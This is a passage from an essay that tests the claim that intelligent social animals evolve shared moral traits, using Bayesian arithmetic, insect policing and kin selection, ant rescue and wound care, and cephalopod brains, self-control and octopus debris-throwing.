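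Honeybees have lost the oxytocin-vasopressin hormone system, yet they nurse larvae and die for the colony. Octopuses have two hormones from this family and mostly live alone. These hormones are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. For insects, the hormones' shared ancestry seems to weaken the case for convergence no more than the shared gene *Pax-6* does for eyes. It is a more serious problem for corvids, because mesotocin, the bird version of oxytocin, acts in a brain network much like ours and seems to affect how they treat companions. Corvids therefore seem best counted as a partly independent case.

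### A worked calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose we start at even odds on the claim that intelligent social animals tend to evolve concern for their companions. If such a species has a 60 per cent chance of showing concern when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false, finding concern in one species favours the claim by three to one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise odds in light of evidence, each independent case multiplies the odds by three.

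Three independent cases give odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. But if the three species inherited their concern from one ancestor, finding it in the first would lead us to expect it in the other two whether or not the claim is true. The other two would then add no evidence, and the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Many real cases fall in between. If shared brain regions or hormones mean that the second and third cases multiply the odds by only 1.5 each, the odds are 6.75 to 1, or about 87 per cent.

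Now add a clear counterexample: a fourth species that is intelligent and social, has a separate history, and shows no concern for its companions. The chance of this is 40 per cent if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false, so the odds halve, to 13.5 to 1 for the independent cases and 1.5 to 1 for those with one origin. A bolder claim suffers more from the same counterexample, even if each supporting case still favours it by three to one:

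| Claim | Chance of concern if true / if false | Three independent cases, one counterexample | Three cases with one origin, one counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such species tend to evolve concern | 60% / 20% | 13.5 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 for |
| Such species nearly always do | 90% / 30% | about 4 to 1 for | about 2 to 1 against |
| Such species always do | 100% / 33% | refuted | refuted |

The claim that *any* intelligent social creature will come to share our values belongs in the last row. But a barely social octopus is not a counterexample, and a honeybee is a doubtful one, because a defender can say that it is not intelligent enough. A kind raven can't confirm Darwin's proposition either, since he thought that only humans had the intellect it required. The raven can support only the weaker claim that social life, together with a raven's degree of intelligence, tends to produce kindness.

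### Problems with comparing species

The first difficulty is that there are few cases, and people tend to count only the successes. About 70 lineages have simple eyespots, and the vast majority of them never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal answer that this does not matter for their purposes, because a handful of separate successes is enough to cast doubt on Gould's claim that outcomes like the camera eye would hardly ever happen again. But the claim that every intelligent social species will become moral requires a very high rate of success, and the rate for camera eyes is low. Humans should not count among the successes either, since they are the species that suggested the hypothesis.

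All of these animals also share a planet and an origin of life. Powell and Mariscal accept that some unknown inherited factor could explain any apparent convergence, and that we could never be certain of ruling it out without evidence from life elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for morality than for eyes, because optics explains why a lens works for any creature that lives in the light, but no comparable law makes concern for others necessary for cooperation.

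Most of the tests come from human psychology, which creates a further bias. Barton and Barrett note that researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether humans are wingless crows. They also argue that a mind cannot be separated from the body it controls. In one experiment, three primate species watched a person perform sleight of hand, and how well they predicted the outcome depended partly on how their own thumbs worked. An animal's performance on a test of kindness that requires it to pull a tray or hand over a token may likewise depend on its body and training.

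Results can differ even within one species. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, found that these magpies delivered food to their group at high rates without prompting. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reported the opposite when the task was to transfer tokens. If the choice of task can reverse the result for one species of magpie, a comparison between a raven in one test and a dolphin in another is of little use. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* reduces this problem by comparing eight corvid species systematically, but it is hard to imagine one test that would suit both a dolphin and an ant.

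People are also more likely to report kindness than indifference. Swimmers whom dolphins push out to sea may drown, so newspapers may hear only from those pushed towards the shore. Suppose that, with enough people watching, we would hear a touching story about a species 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 80 per cent of the time if it is false. Each story then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and three independent stories raise even odds to about 1.7 to 1, instead of 27 to 1. Experiments whose negative results are also published, and field studies that record every encounter, are therefore much stronger evidence than anecdotes.

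Perhaps the most serious problem is deciding how broadly to describe a trait. Blount (2018) points out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that laboratory experiments replaying evolution often give repeatable outcomes if we define the outcomes broadly. For example, the same genes may change, but through different mutations. Nearly every animal has some way of keeping its temperature within limits, but few have blubber. Similarly, nearly every social species has some restraint on violence within the group, but a species that protects strangers with nothing to offer would be much more surprising. Evidence for the broad trait is easy to find but gives little support for the narrow one, so the fact that social animals limit conflict is not good evidence that they will share our values.

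### Same function, different mechanism

Powell argues that ants and humans can be compared despite their differences, because evolution often produces the same function from very different materials. An octopus's eyes develop differently from ours, but they are still eyes. Similarly, he argues, a group that acts together to stop cheats is enforcing a rule, whether its members coordinate by language or by smell. Differences in mechanism can strengthen the case for convergence, because they make it less likely that both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor.

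Barton and Barrett agree that behaviour can converge while the mechanisms differ, but they warn against inferring similar thoughts from similar behaviour. This warning matters more for concern than for rules. We can define rule enforcement by what it does, so Powell's reply works well for rules. Concern is a motive, so asking whether an animal has it means asking about the mechanism. Termites and humans both bury their dead, and Powell explains both practices as protection against disease. But termites do it in response to chemical cues and fading signs of life, so their burials don't show that they grieve. Insect societies could therefore provide strong evidence that enforced rules evolve repeatedly, but very little evidence about whether concern does.

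## Altruism and enforced rules in insect societies

Most worker honeybees die without having laid an egg. They spend their lives feeding their mother's young instead, which is puzzling, because natural selection ought to remove any inherited tendency to leave no offspring. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how the tendency could survive, by counting copies of genes rather than offspring. An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene for helping them can spread through their young even if the helper has none. Selection favours the help when

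*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises. The remaining term, *r*, is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that a gene in the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor.

Suppose a bird can give up one chick to let another bird raise three more. If the other bird is her full sister, their relatedness, *r*, is 1/2. The benefit then counts for 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 chicks, more than the one she gives up, so helping spreads. If the other bird is only a half-sister, *r* is 1/4, the benefit counts for 0.75, and selection works against helping. If they are unrelated, *r* is zero, and no benefit is large enough unless the favour is returned in some way. This is biological altruism, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the helper feels anything for her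 sister.

### Haplodiploidy and the termites

In ants, bees and wasps, a fertilised egg has two sets of chromosomes and becomes a female, while an unfertilised egg has one set and becomes a male. This system, called haplodiploidy, makes full sisters unusually closely related. Their father passes his only set of chromosomes to every daughter, so sisters share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A female's relatedness to her own daughter is only 1/2, so she seems to pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. For some time this looked like the reason worker castes had evolved so often in this order of insects.

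Haplodiploidy explains less about worker altruism than it first seemed to. A female is related to her brothers by only 1/4, because they have none of her father's genes. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) point out in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that a female who raises brothers and sisters equally is, on average, no more closely related to them than to her own offspring. Honeybee queens also mate with about ten males, which lowers the relatedness among workers to about 0.3.

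Termites became eusocial without haplodiploidy. Both sexes have two parents and two sets of chromosomes, so a termite's relatedness to a full sibling is 1/2, the same as to its own young. Hamilton's rule can still explain their eusociality, because selection favors staying at home as soon as a helper adds slightly more than one sibling for each offspring it forgoes. That may not be hard when the nest is safe and founding a new one is dangerous. This explanation assumes that the parents stay faithful, so that the siblings are full siblings, and *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) cites a series of papers that treat monogamy as important in the origin of workers.

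### Why kinship is not enough

Workers in most species of ants, bees and wasps cannot mate, but many still have working ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons. A worker is related by 1/2 to her own son but by 1/4 to a brother, so she would gain by laying. If every worker did so, nobody would feed the brood and the colony would die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how these effects should balance if nothing stopped workers from laying. In a large colony, about (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of the workers should lay, where *r* is the relatedness among workers. This comes to 14 per cent if the queen mated once and 54 per cent in honeybees.

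In a honeybee colony with a queen, at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. When a colony has lost its queen and cannot replace her, about 40 per cent do. Relatedness alone would therefore leave about half the workers producing their own sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think coercion explains the difference. Workers eat each other's eggs, so a worker gains almost nothing by laying and does better to work. They call this enforced altruism. Queenless colonies aren't a perfect comparison, because they are dying and their workers have no later chance to reproduce, but the gap is very large.

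A second comparison, of nine wasp species and the honeybee, supports the same conclusion. Fewer workers tried to reproduce in species whose colonies killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, the reverse of what simple kin altruism predicts. Once the queen and the policing were gone, fewer workers laid eggs in the species with closer relatives, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

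### The policing calculation

A worker's reason to destroy another worker's egg depends partly on how many males the queen has mated with. Suppose she has mated with *k* males and each fathers an equal share of the workers.

Half of a worker's genes come from the queen, and a brother has an even chance of having received any one of them, so her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker is 1/4 through their mother, plus 1/2 if they have the same father. The probability of that is 1/*k*, so their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). The other worker passes half of her genes to her son, so the first worker is half as related to this nephew, or 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), which is less than 1/4 when *k* is more than 2.

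| Queen's mates (*k*) | Relatedness to another worker | To the queen's sons | To other workers' sons | On relatedness alone, a worker should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | leave workers' eggs alone |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | be indifferent |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | destroy workers' eggs |

A worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5 in every row of the table. So each worker in a honeybee colony would gain by laying eggs and by stopping all the others from laying. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested this in honeybees, whose queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and found that workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid male eggs. Only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son.

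One species is weak evidence for the theory, and the first wider comparisons did not support it. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, gathered genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and whose sons the colony raised. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced fewer than a tenth of the males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a larger analysis, of 90 species, that did find the link. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to each other's.

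That hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters, but 14 per cent is still low for species in which, on relatedness alone, workers should let each other lay. Hammond and Keller think the main reason is efficiency, since laying workers forage less and the colony ends up with more male larvae than it can feed. The mathematical model in *Evolution of worker policing* partly supports them, because it shows that the relatedness argument is not robust to small changes in colony efficiency. The European hornet polices its workers although its queen usually mates once. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) suggest another evolutionary reason for policing, a conflict over the ratio of males to females the colony should raise. Policing is not universal, however. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of the males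 in that species.

### Policing of caste and rank, and the killing of drones

A female larva would usually gain by growing up as a queen, since a queen has daughters as well as sons. If honeybee larvae could choose, about half of them should become queens, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, but only about one in 10,000 does. The adult workers determine which larvae become queens by controlling their food. A larva in a large queen cell gets royal jelly, and one in an ordinary cell gets too little to become a queen.

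In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, nurses lack this control. Queens are no bigger than workers and grow in the same kind of sealed cell, so nurses cannot make a larva develop into a worker by underfeeding it. The calculation for a colony with a once-mated queen predicts that 20 per cent of females should become queens, and up to 20 per cent do, though a colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The rest can neither work nor found a colony alone, and the workers soon kill them.

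Larvae in some other stingless bees escape their intended caste by developing into dwarf queens inside worker cells. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, these dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies. With such odds, only about 0.6 per cent of the females in worker cells become dwarf queens. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When resistance is useless*, call this kind of outcome acquiescence. The individual conforms only because coercion has made the alternative worse.

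In some ants with no separate queen caste, one worker breeds while the others wait in a hierarchy below her. When a subordinate *Dinoponera quadriceps* worker tries to overthrow the breeder, the breeder marks her with a secretion, and low-ranking workers seize her by the legs and hold her spread-eagled, which ends the challenge. The workers who restrain her have little chance of breeding whichever ant wins, but the rule they enforce protects the breeder, who also triggers its enforcement.

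Honeybee workers also get rid of their brothers. Drones do no work in the hive, and their only function is to mate with young queens. When food runs short at the end of the season, the workers stop feeding the drones and drag them out of the entrance, and the drones die of cold or hunger. Darwin's educated bees would have thought this killing a sacred duty. Workers expel the drones because they have become useless to the colony, and a colony without a queen will often keep them. The expulsion looks like the harshest form of policing, although the drones have broken no rule.

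### Rescue, surgery and sacrifice

Ants also help each other, sometimes with great precision. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) tied an ant by the waist with nylon thread, half buried it in sand, and gave five other ants seven minutes with it. The trapped ant was a nestmate, a nestmate chilled until it could not move, an ant of the same species from another colony, or an ant of another species. Other tests used a young cricket or an empty snare. Each of the six conditions had nine tests, 54 in all.

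The ants attempted a rescue in all nine tests with an active nestmate and in none of the other 45. They dug, carried sand away, pulled at the victim's legs but never at its delicate antennae, and bit the thread itself. A chemical call for help might trigger digging, but it is harder to explain how a call alone could guide an ant's jaws to the thread. The ants threatened, bit and sprayed formic acid at ants from other colonies and species, and neither helped nor attacked the chilled nestmate. Rescue seems to require an active signal from the victim, so an ant in too bad a state to give one would get no help.

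One to three of the five ants did the rescuing. In a later experiment, Nowbahari, Hollis and Durand (2012) found that foragers gave and received the most help (*Division of Labor Regulates Precision Rescue Behavior in Sand-Dwelling Cataglyphis cursor Ants*). This makes sense because foragers work outside, where the sand collapses.

The African Matabele ant, *Megaponera analis*, lives by raiding termites, whose soldiers bite off some of the ants' legs. According to the review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, raiders carry home 9 to 15 injured nestmates a day. When researchers made injured ants walk home alone, 32 per cent died on the way, mostly killed by spiders, compared with 10 per cent of healthy ants.

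Nestmates treat the injured ants in the nest. In *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023) cut workers' legs and put the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on the wounds. Within 36 hours, 93 per cent of the ants kept alone had died, but only 8 per cent of those returned to their nestmates. The nestmates licked the wounds and sometimes applied a secretion from a gland on the thorax. When the infection was at its height, they used the secretion more often on infected wounds than on clean ones. The researchers then plugged the gland in every ant of some small colonies. All the infected ants in those colonies died, compared with a third in colonies where the glands were open.

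Carpenter ants have lost this gland, and some of them amputate nestmates' infected legs. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) infected leg wounds in 48 Florida carpenter ants, 24 on the femur (the upper part of the leg) and 24 on the tibia (further down). Nestmates bit off the wounded legs of 21 ants with femur wounds, and all 21 survived. The three that kept their legs died. Nestmates amputated none of the legs with tibia wounds, but cleaned those wounds for longer. According to Scimex's *Ants treat each other's wounds and can even do amputations*, about 75 per cent of ants with infected tibia wounds survive with this care and 15 per cent without it.

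The difference in treatment fits the anatomy. Most of the muscle that moves blood through the leg is in the femur, so a wound there slows circulation and probably delays the spread of bacteria. When the researchers amputated legs themselves, they saved ants with femur wounds even an hour after infection. Amputation helped ants with tibia wounds only if it was done immediately, and an ant takes at least 40 minutes to remove a leg. The injured ant does not struggle, and may hold out its leg while another ant cuts through it.

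The ants amputated clean femur wounds about as often as infected ones, so they were responding to where the wound was. The University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025) reports that a second species, *Camponotus maculatus*, also amputates whether or not there is an infection, which more than doubles the survival of injured workers. Waiting for signs of infection would be fatal, so a fixed response works very well, and it could have evolved without any ant knowing what an infection is.

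Workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* treat nestmates that can still recover, but when a fungus has fatally infected a pupa, they take it out of its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, killing it before the fungus can spread. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) asked whether the pupa actively signals workers to do this or just smells ill. They infected some pupae and not others, and kept each one either alone or with two workers. Ants rub their odours off on each other, so the researchers fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which let them subtract the workers' chemicals from those measured on the pupa.

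Two waxy compounds increased only in worker pupae that were infected and not alone. Infected pupae that were alone had equally active immune systems, so the smell is not just a by-product of illness. When the researchers put extract from signalling pupae on healthy pupae, workers also unpacked those more often, though the effect for worker pupae was barely statistically significant.

Queen pupae gave no signal, even after about ten times the dose of fungus. They were recovering rather than selfishly hiding their illness. Their fungal load fell by almost two-thirds from its peak, while that of the workers kept rising. Hamilton's rule explains the signal. A dying worker that would have had no offspring anyway gives up almost nothing by signaling, so *C* is close to zero and even a small benefit to the colony is enough for selection to favor it. In *Lasius*, being past saving triggers the killing,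 whereas a human patient in the same position would still have a claim to care.

### Powell's case for insect norms

Powell considers insects the best example of social norms outside our own species because of this kind of policing. On this account, a norm exists where a community enforces conduct in a many-against-one structure and so settles a conflict between individual and group in the group's favour. The enforcement must be widespread or done by specialists. It must not depend on the offender's rank, on kinship with the enforcer, or on whether the enforcer was the victim, because an animal that objects only when it is robbed itself is protecting its own interests, not enforcing a rule against robbery.

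These conditions exclude most cooperation. Lions live and hunt together, but they do not punish a lioness who hangs back while others take the risks. Chimpanzees who move to a new group may adopt its way of cracking nuts, but there is no evidence that the others mind if they don't. Egg policing in insects meets the conditions more easily. Low-ranking workers do it, regardless of the offender's rank, and it can be 99 per cent effective. Policing arose separately in ants, bees and wasps, and Powell adds a recent termite example, in which subordinates join older breeders to kill younger ones that have lost the contest for the breeding position. The termite case is the most independent of these, but it is less convincing because the older breeders have an obvious interest in the result.

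Critics can object that a worker bee has no choice, and that running through a genetic programme is not following a rule. Powell replies that behaviour is rarely wholly fixed or wholly free, and that human conformity is partly innate too. He adds that insects that survive punishment with an injury or a loss of rank might learn from it. A group of ants offers some support for this, since their laying workers come under attack and their ovaries can then shrink. But the argument does not fit honeybees, the best-known case. Honeyb police enforce the rule by eating the egg and leave the mother alone, so she may never find out, and it is doubtful that any bee is ever punished. As Ratnieks and Wenseleers explain, it is natural selection that adjusts the number of laying workers, over many generations.

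Another objection is that words like "policing" and "punishment" don't literally apply to insects, because insects feel no indignation or shame. A sceptic could say that they have "schnorms" rather than norms. Powell accepts the term "functional social norms" but insists that, as with the octopus's eyes, the shared function matters more than the mechanism. This seems reasonable, but it is a large concession, because if norms don't require moral emotions, finding norms in a species is no evidence of such emotions.

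A biologist might object that kin selection explains all of this without appeal to norms or to groups prevailing over individuals. Powell responds that many queens mate repeatedly and many colonies have several queens, which makes family ties too uneven to matter, and that termites lack the special genetics altogether. The first part of this reply is weak, because multiple mating is the condition under which relatedness favours egg policing, and the comparison of 90 species suggests that relatedness does matter. The termites are better evidence for Powell, as are the hornets that police even though their queen mates only once. In any case, the objection is about why the enforcement evolved. If many workers reliably stop any worker from laying, the structure that Powell calls a norm exists, whichever kind of selection produced it.

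A final worry is that the definition is too broad. Slime moulds and sheets of bacteria also have ways of suppressing cheats. Powell thinks these rarely have the many-against-one structure, and that releasing or withholding a chemical inside a cell is not behaviour, but would accept microbial norms if someone found them. This breadth may be useful for studying how societies hold together. It is less useful for judging whether a society shares our values, because a rule can meet such a broad definition almost regardless of what it protects.

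On that point Powell contrasts human and insect norms in a way that counts against the modern claim. Human norms cover foraging, sharing, teaching and war, while insect norms mainly control who may reproduce. Once individuals cannot gain by breeding, selection can make the rest of their cooperation innate, so it needs no enforcement. In some species the workers have lost their ovaries entirely, which removes both the conflict over reproduction and the norm that controlled it. Human groups have never regulated reproduction in this way for long, so they have to teach and enforce cooperation in every generation. The insects' solution leads away from anything like a conscience, because workers with no temptation to breed don't need one to restrain them.

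### What an individual insect may feel

None of this rules out feeling in the individual ant. Chittka and Rossi (2022), in *Social cognition in insects*, argue against the old view that a colony is intelligent but its members are not. Bumblebees can learn a simple form of tool use by watching a skilled bee, and the technique can then spread through a colony. Some paper wasps recognise each other's faces. In one experiment, wasps watched two strangers fight behind a transparent partition. They were later less aggressive towards a wasp they had seen fight hard than towards an equally fierce one they had never seen. So an insect can keep track of how third parties behave, which judging conduct would require. But these wasps track strength, and they use it to avoid fights they would lose.

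Insects also show positive and negative emotion-like states on the tests researchers use with vertebrates. Chittka and Rossi think it plausible that bees feel good among their nestmates and bad when the brood is hungry or a predator attacks, since natural selection is unlikely to favour social animals that find no reward in company. Their definition of an emotion-like state includes the word "subjective", but the tests measure behaviour, learning and physiology, which leaves open whether bees have subjective experience. The same doubts apply to some extent to rats that pass such tests.

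Chittka and Rossi treat it as an open question whether rescuing ants feel empathy. The ants' snare-biting meets one condition for good evidence of concern, because it fits the victim's particular trouble. But ants neglect chilled nestmates, which suggests that rescuers are responding to a signal instead. In a fair test, perhaps like the one with rats, researchers might check whether an ant will give up food to free a nestmate, and whether it would be just as content to walk away from the signal.

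Even a clear positive result would show only a narrow kind of concern. In the nineteenth century John Lubbock made ants drunk and found that sober ants carried their drunk nestmates home to recover but dropped drunk strangers in a puddle. Chittka and Rossi are right that this selectiveness has no bearing on whether the helpers feel anything, but it does bear on whom they would feel it for. An ant colony recognises its members largely by smell, so any sympathy its workers have probably extends only to ants that smell like the colony.

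### Insects and the checklist

Of the five points on the checklist, insects do best on rule enforcement. Bystanders reliably stop offenders in several separate lineages. Insects also do well on help, if help is judged only by its results. Matabele ants save most of their infected nestmates by treating them, and few mammals are known to do anything comparable. It is unknown whether the helpers feel concern.

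There is no sign that ants object when another ant gets less than its fair share, and the rules that insects enforce tend to make their societies less equal. A honeybee larva's future, for example, depends on which cell it happens to hatch in, and the other bees enforce that outcome. Ratnieks and Wenseleers contrast such enforcement with punishment in human societies, which often protects people from exploitation.

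Restraint of the strong is hard to find because the workers together are the strongest party in a large colony. The queen cannot overpower them. They restrain each other, but nothing restrains them as a group when they turn on a drone or a surplus queen, and they have no reason to spare either. In the snare experiment, the ants threatened or attacked every live outsider they met, even though it was tied down and could not harm them.

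Insect societies most clearly lack anything like a personal right, a claim that an individual can hold against the group even when the group would be better off ignoring it. They also give no weight to an individual's interest in having offspring, whereas in most human societies having children is among the decisions people are least willing to leave to others. For example, a surplus *Melipona* queen develops as her own genetic interest favours, in a cell where no nurse can stop her. Although she has attacked nobody and taken nothing, the workers kill her because the colony already has a queen.

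## Intelligence and embodiment with little social life: octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Apes, ravens and dolphins are intelligent, have bodies that let them act on the world, and live in societies. If they are kind, it is hard to tell which of these traits explains it. Insect colonies have elaborate social lives with very small brains, whereas octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have large brains and very capable bodies, but most form no lasting relationships. They therefore offer a rough idea of what intelligence and a body produce without much social life.

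### An intelligent animal with a short life

An octopus's brain encircles its oesophagus. *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* reports 25 major lobes in the cephalopod brain, whose functions include controlling movement, feeding, colour change and learning. According to Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, the brain combines information from the senses and decides what to do, while the arms, which contain most of the neurons, control the basic movements themselves.

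In the wild, octopuses use these arms to pull clams open, or they drill through the shell and inject a toxin. In laboratories they take lids off jars and work L-shaped food containers out of crevices, even when they cannot see the container. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shell halves across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter. Male mourning cuttlefish can court a female with one side of the body while showing female colours to a rival on the other. Researchers have seen them do this only in front of one female and one rival, perhaps because a second rival might see through the disguise. Amodio and colleagues warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, but argue that trial and error does not explain how octopuses solved some of the laboratory problems.

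Many cephalopods breed only once in their short lives. Some mothers brood their eggs, and one deep-sea octopus did so for more than 50 months, the longest brooding period recorded for any animal. But parents do not look after the young once they hatch. This matters if van Schaik and colleagues are right that felt obligations grew out of parental care, since eggs cannot demand care by begging or throwing tantrums, as dependent young can.

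### The social brain hypothesis

According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved to cope with the demands of group life, such as cooperating, competing and deceiving. Researchers developed it to explain why primates have such large brains. If it held for every species, it would help the modern claim considerably, because every intelligent species would have a social past and a claim about intelligent *social* creatures would cover all intelligent creatures.

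The evidence for it is mixed even among vertebrates, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026). Birds that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains for their size than solitary birds or those in big flocks, but among African mole-rats, solitary species have the larger brains. In one study of primates, a fruit diet predicted brain size better than group size did. A meta-analysis did find that sociality and cognition generally go together, but the vast majority of the studies it covered were of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a test of 567 animals from 36 species in which brain volume was the best predictor of self-control and group size was not a strong one.

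Cephalopods are a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because they became intelligent with little social life. Amodio and colleagues think this happened because cephalopods lost their external shells. About 530 million years ago, the shell of their snail-like ancestors became a buoyancy device, and the brain seems to have become more centralised at around the same time. Then, about 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid, and disappeared in those of octopuses. This let them move into new habitats, where food was often hard to find or extract. It also made them easier prey, which favoured quick and flexible defences. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does best to breed early, so losing the external shell could also explain why cephalopods have short lives when most intelligent vertebrates have long ones.

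The nautilus supports this explanation. It kept its external shell, lives for up to 20 years and breeds several times. Sea slugs and their relatives are harder to explain, because several groups of them also lost their shells and evolved fast lives but never evolved large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when their shells disappeared, whereas sea slugs had to rely on defences such as poison. This is plausible, but it means that losing a shell is not enough by itself to produce large brains. Critics have also suggested that shell loss may have been a by-product of intelligence rather than its trigger, a possibility that Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito discuss in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods*.

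Amodio and colleagues do not rule out social causes of cephalopod intelligence, since little is known about the social pressures on most species. They suggest that mating may have favoured intelligence, because cephalopods have many partners, little time to breed and a real risk of being eaten by a mate. But these pressures would favour fast decisions and deception, and it is hard to see how they would favour concern for others.

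### Brain size, habitat and company

Basava and colleagues tested the ecological explanation across species. They started from a mathematical model in which brains use a lot of energy and an animal can sustain a large one only if what it learns brings in enough food. For animals that learn alone, by trial and error, the model predicts larger brains in rich and complex habitats, and no benefit from living in a group. They read 3,933 papers to collect data on all 79 species for which adult brain measurements exist, about a tenth of living cephalopod species.

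After controlling for body size and relatedness between species, they found larger brains in species that live on or near the seafloor than in open-water species. The association with habitat was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Shallower-water species also tended to have larger brains. Gregarious species had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the data were too uncertain to establish a difference (estimate −0.26 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval −0.60 to 0.17). The estimate was similar for squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not due to the inclusion of octopuses, which are solitary and have large brains.

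These are correlations, and Basava and colleagues point out that larger brains may have allowed some species to move into richer habitats. Their measure of sociality is also crude. They counted a species as gregarious if it usually lives in schools, but squid in a school don't seem to recognize one another individually. The study therefore provides some evidence about the effect of group living on brain size, but very little about the effect of lasting relationships, which hardly any cephalopods have.

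Even so, cephalopods make it very doubtful that intelligence requires a social past. This narrows the modern claim but does not refute it. We cannot assume that an unknown intelligent creature's ancestors had to get along with each other.

### Self-control in cuttlefish

In Darwin's account, conscience depends on an animal's ability to weigh a lasting motive against a strong passing one. Cuttlefish can do something similar with food. Schnell and colleagues adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two, in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021). Each cuttlefish saw two chambers, one with a piece of king prawn that it could eat at once and one with a live grass shrimp, which it preferred. It got the shrimp only if it left the prawn alone until the shrimp's chamber opened. The delay began at 10 seconds and increased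 in steps of 10.

All six cuttlefish waited, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, comparable to those of some large-brained vertebrates. Two others refused to take part. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, some turned away from the prawn as if to distract themselves. The researchers then taught the animals that one of two markers, dark grey or white, meant food, and later switched which one did. The cuttlefish that waited longest also learned faster, but six animals are too small a sample for a firm conclusion.

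Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'* reports that before this experiment, researchers thought only animals with long, social lives had this kind of self-control. Schnell and colleagues suggest that it arose in cuttlefish because they spend long periods camouflaged and motionless and come out only briefly to feed, so they benefit from waiting for good prey. A conscience probably needs self-control, but self-control can serve any purpose. The cuttlefish left the prawn alone to get a better meal for themselves, not to let another cuttlefish have it.

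### Cannibalism and crowding

Many cephalopods eat their own kind. Basava and colleagues found reports of at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, with little information on the rest, and an earlier review of a wider range of species found it in 34. Cannibalism depends on crowding, body size, stress and how much other prey there is. Basava and colleagues suggest that it may have prevented richer social lives by making trust impossible. Limited social life might also have favoured cannibalism, since an animal that never needs its neighbours loses little by eating them.

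Some octopuses do not live alone. Mated pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus have shared dens and food. In Jervis Bay, on the south-east coast of Australia, gloomy octopuses (*Octopus tetricus*) live close together at two sites, where food is plentiful but good shelter seems to be scarce outside a small area. For *In the line of fire* (2022), Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues left cameras on the seabed at one of these sites. In about 21 hours of video from 2015, they counted 1,543 interactions among roughly ten octopuses, including fights, matings and times when one animal reached towards another.

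The octopuses also threw shells, silt and algae. To throw, an octopus gathers material in its arms, brings its siphon underneath and blows the material out with a jet of water. The 2015 video shows 102 throws, and just over half happened during or soon after an interaction with another octopus. Females made 90 of the throws, and two females made about two-thirds of the total. The material hit another octopus 17 times.

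Octopuses also throw debris when they clean their dens, so some hits may have been accidents. The best evidence of aiming is the direction of the throws. Most throws left from between the two front arms, and 11 of these 84 hit another octopus. Of the 14 throws that left from a different position, 6 hit another octopus. More forceful throws also hit more often, but this is weaker evidence because those throws travelled further. In 2016, a female threw material ten times, and five of the throws hit a male in the next den who had repeatedly tried to mate with her. The male ducked four times, and the last two times he ducked before she had released anything.

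Godfrey-Smith and colleagues conclude that some of the throws are probably deliberate. If so, the female may have been trying to drive the male off, and he may have learned to expect her throws. This is a fairly sophisticated social interaction, but it resembles a quarrel between neighbours more than the enforcement of a rule. No other octopus threw anything on her behalf, and the researchers never saw an octopus that had been hit throw something back.

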